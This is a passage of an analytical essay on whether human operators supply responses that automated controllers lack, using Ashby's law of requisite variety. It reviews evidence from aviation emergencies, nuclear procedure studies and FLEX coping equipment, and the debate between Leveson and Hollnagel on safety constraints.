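Woods accepts the first half of this objection. In his 2019 slides, he states that no role is exempt from the rules of adaptive systems and that every capacity to adapt has a boundary. In his plenary lecture for the IEEE Control Systems Society, he makes the same point about all systems, which regularly encounter surprises at their limits. The objection most weakens Weick's version, because if people had to match the complexity of a large system, no crew could be complex enough.

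A good reply on behalf of the other versions is that people need to cover only some of the conditions the controller can't handle. Suppose a system will meet 1,000 conditions and its controller handles 950. Its operators, working without the controller, could handle only 300. If 270 of those are among the controller's 950 and 30 are among the remaining 50, the two together can cover 980. The operators are much worse regulators than the controller, but they still reduce the uncovered conditions from 50 to 20. If all 300 were among the controller's 950, the operators would not add any coverage.

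The value of people depends on whether they fail in different conditions from the machine. They don't need more variety overall. Hochstein says people can conceive of a much wider range of states than the systems they build can, but his argument doesn't depend on this claim.

Learning can raise a person's limit over time, but it does not answer the objection, because a response counts in Ashby's game only if it comes before the outcome. An engineer who revises her model after each incident may handle far more kinds of failure over a career than she could on any single day. But an operator in a ten-minute emergency cannot use a solution that would take a month to work out, although it may help in the next emergency.

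The reply about partial coverage also weakens the conclusion. Twenty conditions remain uncovered, so we cannot conclude that a system is safe because it has people in it. The reply applies equally to anything that fails differently from the main controller. A second automatic system, with other sensors and a different team of designers, might cover the same 30 conditions and make the operators unnecessary for them. Defenders of the argument then have to rely on premise 5 and show that no such system is available.

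The split between 270 and 30 is invented, and for a real system it would be hard to measure. It also depends on how designers connect people to the machine. If the same failed sensor feeds both the autopilot and the pilot's display, the pilot may make the same mistake as the autopilot, unless something else, such as a second instrument or the view from the window, contradicts the reading.

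## Do people supply the missing responses?

Measuring how much people add to a system requires cases in which the designed controller had no adequate response, and a record of what people did next. These cases are hard to find. A pilot who works through the checklist for a failed pump is carrying out a prepared response, so the event supports neither premise 1 nor premise 4. Much of the evidence for human resourcefulness mixes events like this with real adaptation.

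### Technicians and an expert system

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports a study of technicians who diagnosed faults in an electromechanical device with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from rules its builders wrote. The program decided what to test and what the results meant, and the technicians' job was to gather data for it.

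This division of work broke down repeatedly. The technicians met faults the program couldn't handle, special conditions, instructions that left out necessary details, and mistakes that someone had to recover from. They needed to know the device well and take an active part in the diagnosis. For example, an instruction to enter a voltage might omit that the device must be in standby mode. A technician who understands why the program needs the voltage will probably set that mode first. Otherwise, the technician may enter a misleading number, and the program will diagnose the wrong fault even though its logic is correct.

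This supports both premises for one machine from the 1980s. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, because the builders could have fixed some of the gaps, such as the vague instructions, once they knew about them.

### Nuclear crews whose procedures did not fit

Emergency procedures at a nuclear plant specify which instruments operators should check, how to interpret the readings, what to do, and which procedure to turn to next. They are prepared responses, much like the rules in a controller's program. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether crews could handle a complicated emergency just by following the procedures.

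The researchers used training simulators at two American plants to run two emergencies, with a different version of each at each plant. In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's coolant system into the system that removes heat after a shutdown, and from there into another part of the plant. In the other, the reactor lost its normal means of getting rid of heat because the steam generators had no feedwater, while a relief valve on the coolant system also leaked. Up to 11 crews of four or five people took part in each emergency at each plant, which produced 38 runs for analysis. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for useful actions that the procedures had not called for.

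They found six kinds of gap:

- A step told the crew to find and isolate a leak but did not explain how.
- The right procedure existed, but the rules for moving between procedures did not always lead to it.
- The crew had to work out whether a change in the plant came from their own actions or from a fault.
- Some steps did not suit the situation. After restoring the feedwater, for example, crews returned to a procedure that would have cut it off again.
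- The sequence of procedures was unproductive, and the crew had to find a better one.
- The crew had to decide whether to start a safety system by hand when doing so would help with one problem but might delay the solution to another.

Most crews coped with most of these. They consulted plant diagrams and alarm printouts to trace the leaks, and most recognised the steps that would have undone their work. They did worse at deciding whether to start the safety system. The procedures allowed them to start it if conditions degraded, but most crews did not realise they had this choice, and few showed signs of weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Most let conditions worsen to a point for which the procedures gave explicit instructions.

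In every scenario at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had difficulty identifying the problem and dealing with it. The sample is too small to estimate this rate precisely. If exactly four of the 38 runs went badly, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 3 to 25 per cent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although the same crews took part in both emergencies.

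The study is better evidence for premise 4 than for premise 1. Roth and colleagues chose scenarios that would require reasoning, so the number of gaps they found is weak evidence of how often gaps occur in real emergencies. Somebody had also foreseen at least one of the gaps, because the background document for the procedures warned that some steps might undo the recovery of feedwater and that operators would have to use judgement. The crews were also in a training session, so they expected trouble, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift.

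An earlier part of the same project bears on premise 5. The researchers gave two versions of the leak to a computer program that simulated an operator's reasoning, and compared it with crews of training instructors. The program detected disturbances sooner than the crews and traced the implications of those disturbances more thoroughly, partly because following the procedures took up much of the crews' attention. The comparison covered only one type of accident, and the program did not have to carry out the procedures. But it is a reason to doubt that only people could have diagnosed these faults, even in the early 1990s.

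### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Airliners provide much larger numbers. In 2013 a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry reported on how pilots use automated flight systems. Some of its data came from trained observers who rode in the cockpit on 9,155 normal flights. Malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of these flights, and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it into the flight computer.

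A widely repeated estimate builds on the 20 per cent figure. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the American pilots' union, puts it at about 157,000 successful interventions by pilots for every accident involving human error. The article takes a fifth of some 244 million flights over ten years, which is about 49 million. It attributes 80 per cent of the 388 accidents in those years, or about 310, to human error, and divides 49 million by 310.

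This ratio doesn't measure how often people supply missing responses, because it counts every flight with a malfunction as an intervention, even though some of those flights would have landed safely if the pilots had done nothing. It also doesn't distinguish trained responses from untrained ones. The working group says that pilots regularly manage malfunctions with procedures and checklists written for that purpose, and that cases with no checklist, or with several failures and several checklists at once, are rare.

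No one seems to have counted how often a malfunction required a response that nobody had prepared. At a rate of one in 10,000, there would have been about 4,900 such malfunctions in those ten years, still many times the number of accidents, but at one in ten million there would have been about five.

One of these rare cases occurred in 2005, when software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth began using data from an accelerometer that had already failed. The flight computer and autopilot acted on the bad data and disrupted the flight. The crew had no specific instructions in their manuals for assessing or responding to the problem, but they regained control and returned to Perth.

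This was an unanticipated event in Vicente and Rasmussen's sense, but some emergencies fall between unanticipated events and those with a ready procedure. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 1979 study of military pilots that called these emergencies *partly predictable*. Their signs are ambiguous or several faults combine, so the pilot needs to adapt somewhat in judging which procedures apply.

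Crews appear to cope less well in pilots' own reports than in the observers' data. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reviewed 107 relevant reports that pilots had submitted voluntarily to an American safety database between January 1999 and July 2000. Training had prepared the pilots for very few of the types of situation they met. They usually resolved the situations they had trained for, but were often poorly equipped for the others. According to Chandra and colleagues, only 25 of the 107 reports described situations that the crews handled well.

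Some of these gaps were small and easy to fill. One crew had no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Another lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and tried to use a checklist meant only for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Better checklists would remove such conditions from the residual variety, so these cases are not evidence that designers must always leave some conditions to people. Burian and Barshi's sample also over-represents faults that were hard to handle, since pilots have little reason to report a fault they dealt with in a minute.

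### Why neither successes nor failures give the rate

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, argue that airlines and regulators study failures closely but rarely collect data on what people do to prevent them. They illustrate this with the statistician Abraham Wald's work on the armour of Allied aircraft in the Second World War. The military wanted to reinforce the places where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, but Wald recommended reinforcing the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

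The story is also a warning against collecting only successes. The returning aircraft showed only the damage that an aircraft could survive. A collection of famous rescues likewise includes only the emergencies that somebody survived.

The two biases can produce very different estimates from the same events. Suppose 100 flights meet a condition for which nobody has prepared a response, and the crews save 60 of them. Investigators examine all 40 accidents but learn of only six rescues, because the other crews land and report a routine fault. Someone using the investigators' files would estimate that crews succeed 13 per cent of the time. Someone using a book about pilots who saved their aircraft, drawn from the same 100 flights, would estimate 100 per cent.

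The FAA working group found malfunctions in 15 per cent of the 26 accidents it reviewed and in more than half of the 20 major incidents, in which crews prevented an accident. Crews therefore prevented an accident in at least 11 of about 15 events with malfunctions, or nearly three-quarters. That proportion cannot be applied to all flights with serious malfunctions, because the group selected these events for involving flight-path systems and warned that its statistics did not represent how often such events occur.

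### United Airlines Flight 232

The best-known case of pilots devising a response that nobody had prepared began on 19 July 1989. A McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Denver and Chicago with 296 people on board when the large fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the pipes of two of the three hydraulic systems, and the damage to the engine disabled the third. The pilots could still move the control column and pedals, but the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft no longer responded, because a DC-10 can move them only with hydraulic power.

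The designers gave the aircraft three hydraulic systems so that it could survive losing any one or two, but the failure of one engine damaged all three. In its 1990 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to need a procedure. Yet a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems in 1985, after a bulkhead burst and tore away most of its tail fin.

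The DC-10 began to roll to the right. Captain Alfred Haynes closed the left engine's throttle and opened the right's, and the right wing came up. This worked because unequal thrust turns the nose to one side, and the wing on the outside of the turn moves faster and produces more lift. The crew could also raise the nose a little by increasing thrust from both engines, which hung below the wings.

These effects were slow and hard to control. Without its elevators, the aircraft repeatedly climbed and descended in cycles of about a minute each. To damp the motion, a pilot had to add power while the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, then reduce it as the nose came up, which is the opposite of what pilots normally do. The engines also took several seconds to respond. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance engineers for advice, but they had no procedure to offer.

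Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger, offered to help and took over the two throttles while Haynes and the other two pilots dealt with the radio, the landing gear and the approach. By several accounts, Fitch had wondered about the Japanese accident and tried flying with throttles alone in a simulator. If so, he had in a sense prepared part of the response, though out of curiosity and not as a designer.

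The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. They could not extend the wing flaps, so they had to land at about 215 knots instead of the usual 140 or so, and the aircraft was descending several times faster than it should have been. Just before touchdown the nose and the right wing dropped. The aircraft broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived.

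Experienced DC-10 pilots then attempted the same flight in a simulator for the NTSB. They could keep the aircraft in the air, but reaching the runway at a suitable speed and angle was largely a matter of chance. The board concluded that airlines could not usefully train pilots for such a landing, and that the crew's performance had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

In Ashby's terms, the crew used controls already in the cockpit to find responses that the designers had left out of the table. Those responses could keep the aircraft roughly level and bring it down near a runway, but they were too coarse and slow for a safe landing. The outcome was partly acceptable, which a count of covered and uncovered conditions would not show.

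Other crews in the same condition had different results. The Japanese crew kept their aircraft in the air for about half an hour, but it hit a mountain and only four of the 524 people on board survived. In 2003 a missile hit the wing of a DHL cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad, and its crew of three used engine thrust to land it safely. The damage differed in each case, so the three flights do not give a success rate, but they show how much the results of improvisation can vary.

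Flight 232 also shows how teams change their organisation as well as their actions, since Fitch had no formal job on the flight. Naikar and Elix review field studies of such changes. On aircraft carriers, the official hierarchy loosens during complex operations, and junior people with the right information can make critical decisions without approval. Surgical teams reassign tasks when a complication requires skills that the person doing the work lacks. The number of people may have mattered too. Four pilots worked on the problem in the DC-10, and five were on the flight deck of Qantas Flight 32 in 2010 when an engine of their Airbus A380 burst and damaged many systems at once. A modern airliner on a short route usually carries two pilots.

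### How NASA automated the technique

Bill Burcham and other engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center spent the following years turning the crew's technique into a designed response. In their trials, pilots who worked the throttles by hand could usually steer an aircraft roughly where they wanted but could not land it reliably. The engineers had a computer work the throttles instead, in a system they called *propulsion-controlled aircraft*.

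The pilot selects a direction and an angle of descent. The computer compares these with the aircraft's motion and continually adjusts the thrust of each engine to reduce the difference. It makes small corrections early enough to damp the slow up-and-down oscillations that a pilot struggles to control. A NASA pilot landed an F-15 fighter using only engine thrust for control in 1993, and an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, landed the same way in 1995.

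So the computer did this task better than the people who had invented it, once engineers knew the task existed. This supports premise 4, since the crew acted during the emergency and the engineers took years. Premise 5 also became false for one condition, which designers could then have removed from the residual variety. But manufacturers did not make the system standard on their airliners, so a crew that lost all hydraulics would still have to work the throttles by hand.

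### Skills that fade without practice

A designer who automates a process usually leaves a person to watch it and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use and that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may therefore have become an inexperienced one. When something goes wrong, the situation is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before despite now having less. Bainbridge inferred that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

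Airline pilots now work under roughly these conditions. They spend most of their time monitoring flight-deck systems instead of flying by hand, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). In the NASA slides *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), Burian, Barshi and Dismukes report that pilots practise emergency procedures twice a year or less.

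The evidence that relying on automation harms pilots' manual flying skills is suggestive. Almost every group that the FAA working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in these skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect it. A 1995 study the working group cites found that pilots of more automated aircraft made significantly different control inputs from pilots of less automated ones, particularly in abnormal situations. Over 60 per cent of the accident reports the working group reviewed listed a manual handling error as a factor.

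Pilots can perform even an ordinary manoeuvre badly if they seldom use it. When an approach to a runway becomes unstable, pilots may break it off and climb away. Every airline pilot has trained for this manoeuvre, called a go-around. In the observers' data, pilots went around in only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, and 98 per cent of these go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flap setting.

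A simulator experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of surprise. The news article *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a test of emergency training by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 airline pilots three events from standard training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were slower, less appropriate and much more varied when the events came unexpectedly. If the timing alone can disrupt a practised response, premise 4 is less well supported for events that are new as well as unexpected.

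Practice can reduce this difficulty, but only for skills that an airline knows its pilots will need. Nobody can rehearse every unlisted condition, but an airline can train general abilities, such as holding a safe attitude and power setting when the instruments disagree, which the FAA working group recommends for sensor failures. Remote staff who help driverless cars and people who oversee AI agents face the same problem of staying ready without regular practice.

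### Seconds to respond

The crew of Flight 232 had 44 minutes to learn how their aircraft behaved. Many emergencies allow far less. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 at about 2,800 feet over New York, and the crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived. Airbus had designed its checklist for the loss of both engines around a failure at high altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it.

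Investigators later asked pilots to try returning to LaGuardia in a simulator. About half of those who turned back at once reached a runway. In a further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to give the time a real crew would have needed to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and did not reach the airport. Returning was an option in the first few seconds, but no longer was by the time a crew could reasonably have chosen it.

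Chandra and colleagues describe one of the few experiments that timed such responses. In a simulator of a small propeller aircraft, the autopilot's pitch trim, which holds the nose up or down, ran away. Only pulling a particular circuit breaker would fix the fault permanently. The 25 private and other general-aviation pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to do anything and another 35.4 seconds to pull the breaker. The second step took the fastest pilot about five seconds and the slowest almost 110.

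By contrast, the FAA's flight-test guidance allows a three-second delay for a pilot to correct an autopilot malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and a one-second delay on approach. The figures are not directly comparable, since airline pilots have more training and the 10.5 seconds include the time it took to notice the fault. But a designer who counts on a three-second response could be relying on people to handle a condition that many of them would not handle in time.

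Chandra and colleagues also reviewed five airline accidents and drew two general lessons. Experienced crews made well-timed and effective decisions, and time pressure and high workload affected how crews responded. The FAA had selected these accidents as pertinent examples, so they illustrate the two factors but do not show how much either contributes.

### Automation that obstructs recovery

When a controller reaches its limit, it may keep acting, with the wrong response, while a person tries to form the right one. People who make the residual-variety argument usually assume instead that the person takes over at that point.

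Rayo and colleagues (2025) traced what automated systems did, step by step, in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. Automated systems could constrain, counteract or override a crew's attempts to recover. One system could hide another's misbehaviour by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state from which recovery was harder. False alerts led crews to take inappropriate actions, and large numbers of alerts obscured the important ones. Control sometimes passed to the crew late and abruptly. Because systems were connected, backup equipment could fail together with the equipment it was backing up.

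We cannot estimate how often automation obstructs a crew from eighteen events chosen for study, and most of these findings are about what can happen. Rayo and colleagues also found that crews played a central role in resolving the trouble by changing which automatic systems were active. Their work therefore supports premise 4, but it also shows that whether the premise holds depends on the design of the machine.

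Automation can also help crews in emergencies. On Flight 1549, a system that prevents the pilot from raising the nose too far helped during the landing on the river. Chandra and colleagues cite a study of 476 accidents from the 1990s in which inappropriate pilot responses to system failures were less common on the newest aircraft (4 per cent) than on older ones (25 per cent). However, the study counted any departure from the manufacturer's procedure as inappropriate, which would include a successful improvisation.

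Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, both among the five that Chandra and colleagues reviewed, show how the same automatic system can leave some crews able to recover and others not. The system, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 28 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain used two switches to cut electric power to the mechanism MCAS was moving, and the crew completed the flight by hand.

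The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered MCAS more than twenty times but did not use the switches that had saved the earlier flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The switches were available throughout, and the checklist for a runaway stabiliser called for using them. But the crew were also facing several other warnings, and MCAS's intermittent movements of the stabiliser did not look much like the continuous movement that pilots associated with that checklist.

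In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew met a similar fault, identified the right response and used the switches. But by then the aircraft was flying so fast that turning the wheel that moves the mechanism by hand took more force than they could apply. They restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

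## Reducing the disturbances instead of adding responses

After the two 737 MAX accidents, regulators required new training for crews, and Boeing changed MCAS itself. The revised system compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. A single faulty sensor therefore no longer creates an emergency for the crew to handle.

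Under Ashby's inequality, a designer can lower the variety of disturbances or raise buffering instead of adding responses. The controller with 50 responses, each good for ten conditions, can cover at most 500 of the 1,000 conditions it faces. If the designer prevents 600 of those conditions from arising, the controller can cover all 400 that remain, provided its 50 responses suit them.

### Attenuating and amplifying variety

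The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied the law to organisations and called lowering variety *attenuation* and raising it *amplification*. For example, a shopkeeper with 10,000 customers can't negotiate with each one. She attenuates their variety by selling five products at fixed prices, and amplifies her own by letting her assistants settle complaints.

Beer also counted summaries and reports as attenuators, since they reduce what a manager has to read. This can be dangerous when the goal is safety, because a monthly report that merges 300 kinds of fault into one number gives the manager less to deal with but doesn't reduce the faults in the machines. Attenuation helps only if it prevents some of the disturbances or groups together those that can be handled with the same response.

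### What it costs to have fewer conditions

Physical constraints make some conditions impossible. In *Safety-III*, a 2026 paper about healthcare, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of the tubes that deliver medicine, oxygen and liquid food to a patient. With three tubes and three identical ports, five of the six ways to connect them are wrong. If each tube fits only its own port, only the correct arrangement is possible. Telling staff to check the tubes would make mistakes rarer but wouldn't rule them out. However, special connectors are more expensive and less convenient than universal ones, and a nurse who runs out of one kind can't substitute another.

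Interlocks block an action until it is safe. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. A technician who needs to run it with the door open has to bypass the interlock, and may forget to restore it.

Designers can also make the process itself less dangerous. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recommends replacing hazardous materials and removing unnecessary complexity, and ranks backup and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. Many waterworks have replaced chlorine gas with sodium hypochlorite, a strong liquid bleach, so a leak, whatever its cause, no longer sends a toxic cloud over the town. But hypochlorite takes up more space, weakens in storage and gives off chlorine when mixed with acid. In 2016 a lorry driver delivering acid to a factory in Atchison, Kansas, connected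 to the hypochlorite tank by mistake, and more than 140 people sought medical attention.

Standardising a controller's surroundings reduces the number of situations it has to tell apart. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, imagines a factory robot that installs four types of screw and needs more variety when the factory adds two more types. The factory could instead redesign the product to use a single type, though one screw may be too weak for the heaviest joint or too long for the thinnest panel. Air traffic control also relies partly on standardisation. Dulac and colleagues describe how it divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass between them, and reserves some airspace for particular kinds of flight. These restrictions simplify each controller's job, but pilots can't always take the shortest route.

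Slack gives people and machines time to correct a mistake. Suppose aircraft follow one another at 480 knots, and one of them flies 60 knots too fast. It closes a gap of 5 nautical miles in five minutes and a gap of 10 in ten minutes. The wider spacing doubles the time available for a correction but halves the route's capacity, from 96 aircraft an hour to 48.

Stocks are another form of slack. A factory with a day's supply of parts can keep running through any supply interruption shorter than a day, but the stock ties up money, takes up space, and may be dangerous. The gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984 came from a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical that a pesticide plant made and then used in a later step. The safety engineer Trevor Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. With a smaller stock, less gas could have escaped, but any fault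 in making the chemical would have stopped the later step sooner.

Finally, an operator can restrict where and when a system runs, as the maker of an automated vehicle does with an operational design domain. How much is lost depends on how urgently people need the service. Dulac and colleagues note that an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather during peacetime exercises with little loss, but in war it may have to launch them anyway. If a driverless taxi stays off the road in snow, its customers have to find another way to travel, and some may drive themselves through the same snow. The taxi also needs a safe way to stop if snow starts to fall during a journey.

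### Leveson's case against Hollnagel

Leveson argues that safety engineers have used such methods for generations, and that Hollnagel misdescribes their work. In a 2014 book, Hollnagel contrasted two approaches. *Safety-I*, which he says prevails, reacts to accidents, looks for whatever failed, and treats people mainly as a hazard. *Safety-II* studies how work normally succeeds and treats people as a source of flexibility.

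In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man that she does not recognise from 40 years in the field. She says that she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns".

In the 2026 paper, Leveson says engineers instead identify *hazards*, the states of a system that can lead to a loss, and try to eliminate them. If they cannot, or if it would cost too much, they make the hazards rarer, and then look for ways to limit the harm. Her own version of this approach treats accidents as failures of control. Designers decide on *safety constraints*, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and use equipment, procedures, training and oversight to enforce them. She defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain these constraints when something unplanned happens.

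This approach does not need a complete list of causes. A rule that keeps aircraft apart protects them whether the trouble starts with a tired pilot, a software fault or something nobody has thought of, as long as controllers can still enforce it. People can work however they like within the constraints, and Leveson wants the system to stay safe even when people violate them.

She seems right about what engineers believe. The IAEA tells designers to keep revising their lists of events, and the automated-vehicle standard ISO 21448 assumes that some hazardous scenarios are unknown. But a company can accept that its procedures are incomplete and still punish workers who depart from them. One engineer's experience, however long, cannot show how often this happens.

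Leveson's disagreement with Hollnagel about the role of people is also smaller than her tone suggests. She says that engineers keep people in systems because they can deal with unexpected events. She mainly adds that the design must make this possible. At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, trained operators could do little after the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment. She says that the flooding stopped them from shutting down the nuclear reaction, but the reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake. Her point about design still holds, because the operators needed electricity to cool the fuel, which goes on producing heat after a shutdown.

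Leveson is less convincing about how safety affects productivity. In 2020 she wrote that the most effective safety measures increase productivity, but the hospital connectors in her later paper are a safety measure that makes work less efficient. Dulac and colleagues likewise accept that designers link the parts of a system tightly because this often makes it more capable and efficient. Preventing an accident can save a great deal of production, but a constraint may also reduce production slightly on every day when no accident would have happened.

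### Constraints that remove responses

Woods and Hollnagel belong to the *resilience engineering* school, which studies how people and organisations cope with surprises. In his chapter for Le Coze and Journé, Woods argues against relying on control, though he does not answer Leveson directly. He calls it a rationalisation to believe that an organisation can block variability and so have little need to adapt. This belief, he says, assumes that surprises are rare and easy to recognise, that managers can revise plans faster than events unfold, and that trouble in one part of a system will not spread to others. He thinks these assumptions are rarely true and never stay true for long.

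Woods also says that pressure to comply with plans inevitably makes a system more brittle. "Inevitably" is too strong, since an air traffic controller who follows a rule to keep aircraft far apart has more time to adapt when something goes wrong. His argument is also more about pressure on people than about physical constraints, such as a connector that fits only one port.

Physical constraints can also remove responses that people need. Le Coze and Journé's book describes a train that crashed and caught fire at Meudon, near Paris, in 1842. Railway staff had locked the carriage doors after departure, so many passengers could not get out, and 55 people died. Locking the doors stops passengers from falling out of a moving train, which removes a disturbance (a row in Ashby's table), but it also removes the response of leaving through the door (a column). The railway stopped locking the doors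 after the fire.

Leveson accepts that this can happen, citing the locked cockpit door. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. She defends the lock because attempts to break into a cockpit are much more likely than a case like this. She adds that crews now have override codes, but the Germanwings aircraft already had an emergency code, which the person inside could block. The designers allowed blocking so that a hijacker could not get in by forcing a crew member to reveal the code. An override that nobody inside could block would have let the captain in, but it would also let in a hijacker who had obtained the code, because the lock cannot distinguish the two situations, even though they require opposite responses.

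Designers can often keep many of the benefits of a constraint by making it removable in an emergency. For example, a train door can have an emergency handle behind a plastic cover, which prevents most accidental openings and still lets passengers escape from a fire. This works only if people misusing the option are less of a danger than the emergency.

### FLEX and emergencies without a named cause

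In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. The industry responded with a programme called *FLEX*, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", which tried a middle course between listing every emergency and relying on people to improvise. The industry provided general-purpose equipment that could help in many emergencies, including ones nobody had listed.

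Planners who follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) assume that every reactor on a site loses two things at once. One is alternating-current (AC) power from the grid and the emergency generators. The other is normal access to the *ultimate heat sink*, usually a river, lake or sea that takes away the plant's heat. The guide states that "no specific initiating event is used". The staff then respond in three phases:

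1. They keep the fuel cool with installed equipment that does not need AC power, such as steam-driven pumps, and switch off unnecessary loads to save the batteries.
2. They bring portable pumps and generators from stores on the site and connect them to the plant.
3. They obtain more equipment from elsewhere and keep going until permanent systems work again.

A site with two reactors normally needs three portable pumps, in case one fails. Each essential function also has a second connection point or method in case debris or floodwater blocks the first. For the third phase, the industry shares two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix. Southern Nuclear (2021), which manages them, says that each has five sets of equipment and can deliver one to any American plant within 24 hours.

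FLEX does not depend on naming the cause, because very different events can leave a plant with the same needs. An earthquake, a flood or something nobody has imagined may cut off power to the pumps that send water to hot fuel. A portable pump can help in each case, so it is another response with a large k. The guide therefore organises the work around the functions staff must maintain: cooling the fuel in the reactor, cooling the used fuel in its storage pool, and keeping the containment intact. It does not cover repairing the damaged plant, because nobody can know in advance what condition the plant will be in.

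Buffering makes FLEX easier to carry out. The AP1000, a newer reactor, can keep its fuel cool for 72 hours without AC power, so the NRC's order required its owners to add plans only for the third phase. The reactor's operators have three days to get help, whereas the crews in many of the aviation emergencies had minutes or seconds.

Planners must still consider causes when deciding how to protect the equipment. The guide lists earthquakes, floods, high winds, extreme cold and extreme heat. Material published by the NRC describes a plant whose diesel pumps might stand outdoors for hours at −29 °C before anyone started them. Under the instructions, staff would add anti-gel to the fuel only when they started the pumps, by which time wax could already have formed.

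The regulation that replaced the order (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, as of July 2026) requires owners to train staff and to protect the equipment against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis, but no larger. A flood big enough to disable the plant might therefore disable the portable pumps too, unless the owner has gone further than the rule requires.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2014), an American advocacy group, told the NRC that the programme's assumptions limited it to events "barely beyond" the design basis. It also wanted stores that a single event was less likely to destroy, and pumps that would work at both high and low reactor pressure. The first criticism seems fair, because planners using the guide assume that every reactor shuts down successfully, that the batteries keep working, and that protected electrical distribution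 equipment survives. At Fukushima Daiichi, much of the distribution equipment and some of the batteries failed, so FLEX planning starts from less damage than occurred in the accident that led to it.

### FLEX in practice

The best estimate of what FLEX adds comes from a storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds that probably reached nearly 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power lines. Both emergency generators worked until the staff restored outside power about 25 hours later. The staff discussed moving the FLEX equipment into position but decided not to.

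The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) estimated the chance that such an event would have damaged the reactor core at about 1 in 1,250. Without FLEX, the estimate would have been about 1 in 125. The benefit is large, but it comes from a model of what the staff and equipment would have done. The analysts assumed that FLEX equipment was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. A review of early data had found portable generators 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start, so the true benefit may be smaller.

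Equipment for rare emergencies spends most of its life in storage, where faults can go unnoticed. The NRC's *FLEX Equipment Design Control, Maintenance, and Testing* (2020) describes problems at River Bend in Louisiana, where none of the five FLEX generators would run properly in the autumn of 2019 until the supplier worked on them. Two of them, the main generator for charging the batteries and its spare, could not have done their job in an emergency. The plant had been testing the generators every three to six months, although the supplier recommended running them every two to four weeks. The following spring, the staff found the wrong circuit-breaker settings on all five, so switching to a spare would have been little help. At the Clinton plant in Illinois, someone had reversed the connections on a generator, which could have made motors run backwards and damaged safety equipment.

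FLEX therefore costs money and staff time every year, even if no plant ever needs it. The NRC put the cost of the final regulation at about $141 million in present value. That figure probably leaves out much of what FLEX cost, since plants had already met most of the regulation's requirements under earlier orders. The NRC also warned that stronger protection could be substantially more expensive.

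According to the NRC, many plant owners also use the equipment to reduce risk while a permanent safety system is out of service. This is a sensible use of pumps and generators that would otherwise stand idle. But if an owner relies on them to keep a reactor running through longer repairs, fewer independent backups remain for the unexpected events the equipment was meant for.

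## What training on broad data changes in the argument

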